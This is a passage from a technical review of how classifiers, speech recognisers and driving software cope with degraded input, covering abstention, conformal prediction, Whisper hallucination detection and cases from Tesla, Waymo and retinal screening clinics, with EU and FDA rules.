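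Temperature scaling can't repair the foggy case. With two classes it never changes how inputs rank by confidence, and with more classes it changes the ranking only somewhat. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that it clearly improved ECE but not abstention. Ensembles helped because they changed the order in which inputs were refused. The paper also found that abstention fell further short of the ideal as the data moved away from the training distribution.

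Lehmann and colleagues measured how much accuracy improved when their satellite image classifiers declined to classify the 10% of inputs with the lowest confidence. The gain shrank to about zero as corruption increased, and was slightly negative for a few encoders.

Part of this decline was unavoidable. At the highest cloud severity, average accuracy was 15%, so even a perfect choice of refusals would have raised it only to 16.7%. But the choice of refusals also got worse, as the area between the actual risk–coverage curve and the best possible one rose from 0.038 on clean pictures to 0.187 at cloud severity 3. Judging by the average accuracies, refusing at random would give areas of roughly 0.15 and 0.37, so confidence had become a much worse guide to which pictures to refuse, but was probably still better than chance.

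### Three detectors that people confuse

Systems that refuse inputs may be checking the signal, its resemblance to the training data, or the likely correctness of the answer. These checks can disagree:

- A signal-quality detector estimates how damaged the input is. It alone would object to a grainy photograph of a cat if the model had trained on many grainy photographs and recognised the cat easily.
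- An OOD detector estimates whether the input is unlike the training data. It alone would object to a sharp cartoon of a cat that a model trained on photographs labelled correctly and confidently.
- An error detector estimates the chance that the answer is wrong. It alone would object to a sharp, ordinary photograph of a dog whose breed looks almost the same as another breed in the training data.

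The right response also depends on the problem. The user can retake a grainy photograph, but a second photograph won't settle the dog's breed. If the object is outside the classes the model has learned, any class the model picks will be wrong.

Common quality scores are poor error detectors because they are designed to match human opinion. Wang, Zhang and Lin (2025), in *Image Quality Assessment for Machines*, damaged 10,000 photographs in 250 ways and recorded how 75 models responded. Seven human-oriented scores had rank correlations of only 0.20 to 0.33 with classification accuracy. A network trained on the models' responses reached 0.66 for classification and 0.74 for object detection. It did best when the damage was strong and uniform, and worse when it was slight or mainly in the background.

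*Image Quality and the Reliability of Fabric-Density Measurement* (2026) found the same weakness with a program that counts threads in smartphone photographs of cloth. None of five general quality scores usefully ranked the program's errors. DNSMOS, a widely used score for sound, was trained on human ratings of noise suppressors. It works less well for other kinds of damage, according to *Towards Real-Time Generative Speech Restoration with Flow-Matching* (2025).

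Many OOD detectors treat low confidence as a sign of an unfamiliar input. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this confuses uncertainty about which label is right with uncertainty about whether the input resembles the training data. A picture showing several objects can make a classifier undecided even though the picture is typical of its training data, while a classifier trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane "dog". With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar pictures, confidence-based detectors also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

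Measuring how far an input's features lie from those of the training data has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used feature distance to detect dogs. The method scored 0.537, compared with 0.5 for guessing, because training had not required the network to learn features that separate cats from dogs. Training a network to give low confidence on unusual pictures improved detection on most tests, but it lowered accuracy on altered pictures of familiar objects by more than 10%, which makes it a poor choice for a camera that must keep working in rain.

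### Conformal prediction

Instead of refusing, a system can return several possible answers. Conformal prediction builds this set so that it contains the right answer with a chosen probability, called its coverage. (This is different from coverage in abstention, which is the share of inputs answered.)

For 90% coverage, an engineer runs the model on 999 labelled pictures it did not train on and records the probability it gives each picture's correct class. The hundredth-lowest probability becomes the cut-off, and the set for a new picture contains every class with at least that probability. If the cut-off is 7% and a new picture gets 70% for "car", 20% for "van", 6% for "lorry" and 4% for "bus", the set is car and van.

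The guarantee requires the old and new pictures to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 pictures is equally likely. If the pictures are ranked by the probability the model gives to their correct class, the new picture is then equally likely to have any rank, so it falls among the lowest 100 10% of the time. If the old pictures are clear and the new one is foggy, a low rank is more likely and the true coverage is below 90%. Conformal risk control, which limits other kinds of average loss, also needs exchangeable data (*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, 2026).

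*Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) measured the loss of coverage on ImageNet-C, with a target of 90%. At the highest severity, coverage averaged over noise, blur and compression was 86.6% for CLIP and 70.0% for SigLIP, a similar model. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, the average set contained between 146 and 271 classes, depending on the model. Sets that large are not useful, and they still missed the right answer more often than the target allowed.

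For changing streams, Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the method after every input:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − errₜ)

α is the target error rate, αₜ is the error level used to build the current set, and γ is the step size. The latest error, errₜ, is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. A lower αₜ produces larger sets.

If the target and starting level are both 0.1 and the step is 0.01, a miss lowers the level to 0.1 + 0.01 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.091, while a correct set raises it to 0.101. One miss therefore cancels nine correct sets, which keeps misses near one in ten.

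The long-run miss rate is guaranteed however the data change. A miss is impossible when the level is 0 or below, because the set includes every class, and certain when the level is 1 or above, because the set is empty. The level therefore stays between −0.01 and 1.01. Adding up all the updates shows that misses can exceed the target by at most (0.1 + 0.01) ÷ 0.01 = 11, so 10,000 inputs produce at most 1,011 misses.

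This does not guarantee 90% coverage in each condition. If one picture in ten has glare, the sets could miss the correct class 55% of the time in glare and 5% of the time otherwise, and the overall miss rate would still be 10%. A useless program could also meet the guarantee by returning every class nine times out of ten and an empty set otherwise. And the method needs the correct answer after each input, which is rarely available when a camera is in normal use.

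### Catching hallucinated text

Confidence is a weak guide even to ordinary transcription errors. Huo and colleagues set a threshold on Whisper's confidence scores so that the share of wrong word pieces accepted equalled the share of correct ones rejected. That share was about 25% at the mildest noise levels and 28.8% between −18 and −5 dB. Correcting only the scores that seemed suspiciously high cut expected calibration error in the noisier range from 8.6 to 3.6 points, but left the shares of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected word pieces almost unchanged.

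Whisper also has a built-in check for silence, which discards a segment if the model's probability of "no speech" is high and its average confidence in the text is low. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues found that 86.9% of clips without speech passed this check in Whisper large-v3, because invented text often has high confidence. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports an earlier test in which the same model wrote text for 40.3% of such clips. The two tests used different sounds and definitions, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

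A separate speech detector can stop silent stretches from reaching the recogniser, but it also blocks some speech. The toy detector, for example, blocks about 19% of speaking seconds when interference is at 0 dB. Lowering its threshold would let through more speech but also more noise. No speech detector can catch words that a recogniser invents while someone is talking.

Another simple filter deletes phrases that Whisper often invents. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), two phrases made up about 35% of hallucinations on clips without speech. People also say these phrases, and the paper warns that always deleting them could remove real speech in many cases.

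*From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on real speech, using 3,611 Whisper large-v3 transcripts in which people had marked the hallucinations. A detector based on Whisper's average confidence, its no-speech probability and a measure of repetition had an F1 of 23.6%. The published results imply that about 15% of the test recordings contained hallucinations, so flagging every recording would have given an F1 of about 26%. A different threshold might have done better, but these built-in scores are a poor basis for detecting hallucinations.

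A small network that took the internal values of Whisper's decoder as input did much better. It caught 66.7% of the hallucinations, with an F1 of 62.1%. Its published accuracy and precision imply false alarms on about 9% of the good transcripts. Adding a text classifier reduced false alarms to about 5% and raised F1 to 68.3%, but that classifier compares the output with a correct transcript, which a live system doesn't have.

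Even a 9% false-alarm rate creates a lot of extra checking when hallucinations are rare. If 1% of 10,000 transcripts contained a hallucination, the rate Koenecke and colleagues reported for Whisper, the detector would catch about 67 of the 100. It would also flag about 850 good transcripts, roughly 13 for every hallucination caught.

Repeated decoding means transcribing the same recording several times and checking whether the transcripts disagree. Whisper already decodes a recording again, with more randomness, when its first transcript fails built-in checks, but a confident hallucination passes those checks and triggers no second attempt. Comparing transcripts may not help either if the recogniser hallucinates the same stock phrase each time.

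*Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (2026) estimates confidence using several candidate transcripts from a single search. On recordings of conversation, this reduced the largest gap between confidence and accuracy for word pieces from 24.7 to 7.5 points. The result is good evidence that the confidence scores improved, but it does not show what share of hallucinations they would catch or how often they would raise false alarms.

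Training a recogniser to output no text when the signal is too uncertain may work better than checking its text afterwards. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a system for whispered speech, wrote text for 4.5% of noise-only files, compared with 25% to 36% for four other recognisers. Its developers assembled the test files themselves, so the advantage may be smaller on other recordings.

### The cost of refusing too often

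Refusing an input is worthwhile only if the expected cost of a mistake exceeds the cost of the alternative. For the clear pictures in the invented example, suppose each mistake costs $10 and a person checks every refused picture and is always right. Answering everything costs $1,350. If each check costs $1, refusing the 400 least confident pictures reduces the total to $700. If each check costs $5, refusing the same pictures raises the total to $2,300.

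The fallback also has to be better than the model. For fabric photographs, *Image Quality and the Reliability of Fabric-Density Measurement* tested a rule that sent doubtful scenes to GPT-6.1-sol, a much more general model, but this barely changed the error. In a moving car, a slow fallback can be as bad as none, because at 100 kilometres an hour the car travels 28 metres for every second the driver takes to work out what is wrong.

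A speech service that rejects unclear recordings will probably reject recordings from people with speech disorders or unfamiliar accents more often than those from other users, and asking these people to repeat themselves may not help. An overall refusal rate of 5% could mean 3% for most users and 43% for the remaining one in twenty. Operators should measure refusal rates separately for each group of users and each recording condition, as they do error rates.

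## What do failures in deployed systems show, and what do regulators require?

Much of the danger from bad input in deployed systems comes from how they respond. A car's software may miss the problem, warn the driver too late, or stop the car where it blocks the road. The best-documented recent cases involve Tesla and Waymo cars, and an older medical case shows the problems caused by refusing too many images. The main laws in the EU and the US require companies to test, monitor and repair such systems, but they rarely set numerical limits on errors.

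### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes the car while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. In mid-2021 Tesla began to switch from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also added a degradation detection system, software meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, opened an inquiry into Tesla's FSD driving software in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had counted nine, including one that killed a person and another that injured someone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes a common pattern in the crashes the agency reviewed, in which the software did not detect ordinary conditions that impaired the cameras, or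 gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records showed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it to the agency on 27 June 2024 and started work on an update to the detection system the next day. Tesla later judged that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

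On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. It stated concerns about both the original and the updated software, and planned to examine six more recent incidents. An engineering analysis is the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe*. In July 2026 the agency was still collecting evidence and calling the failure an "alleged defect", so the late and missing warnings were at that point findings about particular crashes, not an established safety defect.

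Nine crashes are also too few to show how often the software fails. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying relevant crashes consistently, so the agency suspects under-reporting. Calculating a failure rate requires the distance driven too. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but a fair comparison with human drivers would need the mileage in fog and glare.

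NHTSA's July letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), contains 24 requests. The agency asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how long the system takes to detect reduced visibility, to alert the driver, and then to disengage. Tesla's answers were due by 12 August.

These figures determine whether a car can stop in time. A car travelling at speed v can stop within a distance d if

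v × t + v² ÷ (2a) ≤ d

where t is the delay before braking starts and a is the deceleration. Suppose glare cuts the distance at which the cameras can detect a stopped vehicle from 150 to 40 metres. With a delay of 1.5 seconds and hard braking (7 metres per second, each second), the highest safe speed falls from 131 to 55 kilometres an hour. If the driver has to do the braking and the warning adds two seconds to the delay, it falls to 34. At motorway speed, a warning that comes only when the obstacle is in range is useless. The software has to react to the glare itself, before it has detected any obstacle.

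Warning early and often is also risky, because drivers may learn to ignore a system that sounds an alarm at every patch of mist. NHTSA asked Tesla how often its visibility detector was right and wrong, and whether changes that reduced false braking had made the system miss more real hazards. It also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024.

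Another request concerns 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". FSD's safety depends on a driver who is ready to take over, and a driver who believes that statement has less reason to stay ready. The agency writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle.

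### The dispute over radar

Radar measures the distance and speed of objects with radio waves, which pass through fog and dust far better than light does and are unaffected by sun glare. Cameras all depend on light, so one cloud of dust can degrade several of a car's cameras at once, and adding another camera gives little protection. This is the main argument for radar as a backup. Electrek reports that Tesla engineers warned Musk that cameras blinded by rain or sun could cause crashes, and that Musk overruled them.

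Musk argued, in messages that Electrek's editor has published, that cameras had become so good that "radar actually reduces signal/noise". Ordinary car radar does locate objects poorly from side to side. The width of its beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. With a wavelength of 4 millimetres and an antenna 10 centimetres wide, that is 0.04, so the beam is 4 metres wide 100 metres away, slightly more than a traffic lane. The radar may then be unable to tell a stopped car from a metal sign beside the road. If the cameras show a clear road and the radar reports an obstacle, the software must choose between them. Braking for a sign could cause a rear-end collision, but the radar is no use if the software always overrules it.

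Musk conceded in the same messages that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed. Electrek's editor, an open critic of Tesla's decision, replied that it did exist, and writes that it is now common.

Both sides have a point, since the value of a second sensor depends on how the software weights it. A coarse radar adds little to good cameras on a clear day. In glare or dust, the software should rely more on the radar, but it can do so only if it detects that the cameras are impaired. NHTSA doubts that Tesla's software can do this reliably, so restoring the radar without improving that detection would not have fully solved the problem.

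The nine crashes can't settle the dispute, because NHTSA's papers don't compare the same situations with and without radar. Tesla has given the agency an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. Electrek, whose editor has not seen the document, guesses from the title that it shows radar catching hazards that cameras miss.

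### Waymo's cars and floodwater

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has kept several types of sensor. In *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), Waymo describes its cameras, radar and lidar as complementary in bad weather and says that an automatic cleaning system with heating elements keeps them clear, but it gives no accuracy figures for rain, fog or snow. Waymo also restricts when its cars operate according to local conditions and sometimes stops the service altogether, as it did in San Francisco after a flash flood warning on Christmas Day 2025 (Small, *Waymo Shut Down San Francisco Robotaxis on Christmas*, 2025).

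More sensors did not prevent trouble with floods. In Waymo's account, included in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* describes what was apparently the same car being swept into a creek in San Antonio by floodwater.

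Recognition worked at least well enough in this case to identify the danger, but planning, the part of the software that decides what the car should do, made the wrong choice. Recognition and planning are not fully separable, because cameras and lidar can detect the surface of muddy water but not how deep it is. The planner had to act on an uncertain estimate, and it should have stopped the car because an error could destroy it.

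The same day, Waymo used weather rules and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when those roads might flood. It then recalled the software in all 3,791 of its driverless vehicles. The restrictions, an interim remedy, did not improve recognition or planning, and they work only when Waymo can predict a flood. A month later, another empty car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood alert. Waymo, which uses those alerts to plan its service, then stopped operating in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. It had already stopped in San Antonio.

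On 18 November 2026, Waymo's cars in San Francisco made the opposite mistake. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a car that stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few lanes still passable. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) attributes traffic jams to several of the company's cars. One passenger reported spending an hour and a half in a car that pulled over about ten times.

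The car on Oak Street presumably noticed the water, since it stopped before reaching it. It may have overestimated the depth, which would be a recognition error, but the published accounts don't establish this. Staying in a lane that other traffic needed, instead of backing away or turning off, was a planning failure. The cars' caution in November may have resulted from changes Waymo made after the spring floods, though none of the reports shows that either.

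The same passenger could not reach Waymo's support staff and suspected that too many people were calling at once. A storm can make every car need help at the same time. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 normally needs three minutes of a remote worker's attention every ten hours, five workers are busy on average. If every car stopped as often as this passenger's did, the fleet would need about 330 workers.

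Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced the number of cars on the road beforehand, but it did not suspend the service until about 11 a.m., some 40 minutes after the car blocked Oak Street. This account comes from *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026) in The Machine Record, a register of incidents compiled from press reports. Waymo acted earlier for the next storm, stopping all rides from 4 a.m. on 23 November and citing the forecast, exceptionally high tides and public safety advice, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

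Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who specialises in automated driving, told TTNews that pausing is right in the short term, but that a taxi service eventually has to work in bad weather. Pauses also make safety records harder to interpret. If a company keeps its cars off the road in storms, its crash rate covers only the weather it chose to drive in. It would be misleading to compare that rate with one for a system that drivers use in fog.

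Stopping is not always a safe fallback for a car on the road. Waymo's cars stopped in junctions and traffic lanes during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* argues that this shows a gap in SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines levels of driving automation. Under the standard, a driverless car in difficulty should reach a "minimal risk condition", and Smith wants the standard to set minimum requirements for that condition.

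### Refused images and wrong notes in clinics

In 2020, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google published a study of 11 clinics in Thailand where nurses used a Google program to check photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. In the first six months, the program rejected 393 of 1,838 photographs (21%) as too poor to grade, which created extra work for patients and nurses. One cause was room lighting, because the pupil has to be wide for a good photograph and few of the clinics had a room that the nurses could darken.

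Because each patient has two eyes, the share of patients with at least one refused photograph could be higher than 21%. It would be 38% if refusals for the two eyes were independent, and 21% if both eyes' photographs were always refused together.

Under the original rules, patients whose photographs were refused had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey and a day without pay. Nurses found this frustrating when they could see nothing wrong in the photograph, and some discouraged patients from taking part. The refusals may have been correct, since a dark photograph can hide early disease, but the system refused a fifth of all images, which made the required trips too great a burden. Google's team then changed the rules so that a specialist would first review the refused photographs along with the patient's records.

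The program's recognition was accurate in a later study of nine Thai clinics, which Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues published in 2022. It detected 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for specialists who read the same images, with a similar rate of false alarms.

A randomised trial at UCLA Health, published in 2025, tested two programs that draft medical notes from recorded consultations. Some of the 238 doctors in the trial used one of the programs, and they reported that clinically significant errors occurred "occasionally". This is evidence that errors reach draft notes in ordinary practice. But it can't show how many were due to poor sound, because such a program can also invent a word or summarise a correct transcript badly, as well as transcribe a word wrongly.

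### What the law requires

In the EU, the AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and systems that identify people remotely from their faces. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions. They must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise in its environment. They can do this through redundancy and fail-safe plans. The article sets no maximum error rate for noisy or incomplete input.

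The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as biometrics, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, which the EU regulates through separate vehicle-approval laws.

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software, and a maker normally needs its permission before making a significant change to an authorised device. Since a change in the law in 2022, the maker can ask for that permission in advance with a predetermined change control plan. FDA guidance from December 2024 describes three parts:

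- a list of the planned changes
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each new version
- an assessment of the benefits and risks

For a retinal screening program, a plan might allow yearly retraining on photographs from new cameras. The maker could release each new version without a new application, but only if that version detected at least 90% of serious cases in a fixed test set and refused no more than 10% of photographs. Under a similar rule in the EU's AI Act, systems that continue to learn do not need a new assessment for changes that the provider specified at the first one.

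Under US road-safety law, by contrast, carmakers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA does not approve software before its release but can seek a recall if it finds a safety defect. Waymo could therefore restrict its whole fleet within a day of the April flood, and Tesla could stop using radar and make its visibility alert less conspicuous without the agency's permission. States also have their own powers. In November 2026, California temporarily barred Waymo from freeways after incidents that included cars entering a construction zone.

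These rules make some remedies easier to use than others. Training on degraded data fits easily into all of them because engineers can finish it before approval. Advance plans make scheduled retraining much easier for medical software, if the maker can obtain enough correct labels to run the promised tests. A denoiser added after approval is harder to justify because it changes the input to a model that the regulator assessed without it.

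Test-time adaptation is the hardest remedy to reconcile with these rules. The FDA's guidance allows automatic updates, but the maker has to specify the changes and tests beforehand, which is difficult for a model that alters its weights after every batch. Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Learning from pseudo-labels carries a very similar risk. A method that restores the original weights after each input would be easier to defend, because engineers could test the whole procedure in advance.

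Abstention and backup sensors fit Article 15 well because both can serve as fail-safe measures. But neither Article 15 nor the FDA's guidance sets a general limit on how often a system may refuse an input. A maker can therefore improve the accuracy it reports by refusing more of the difficult inputs, unless the regulator or the buyer also asks for the refusal rate.
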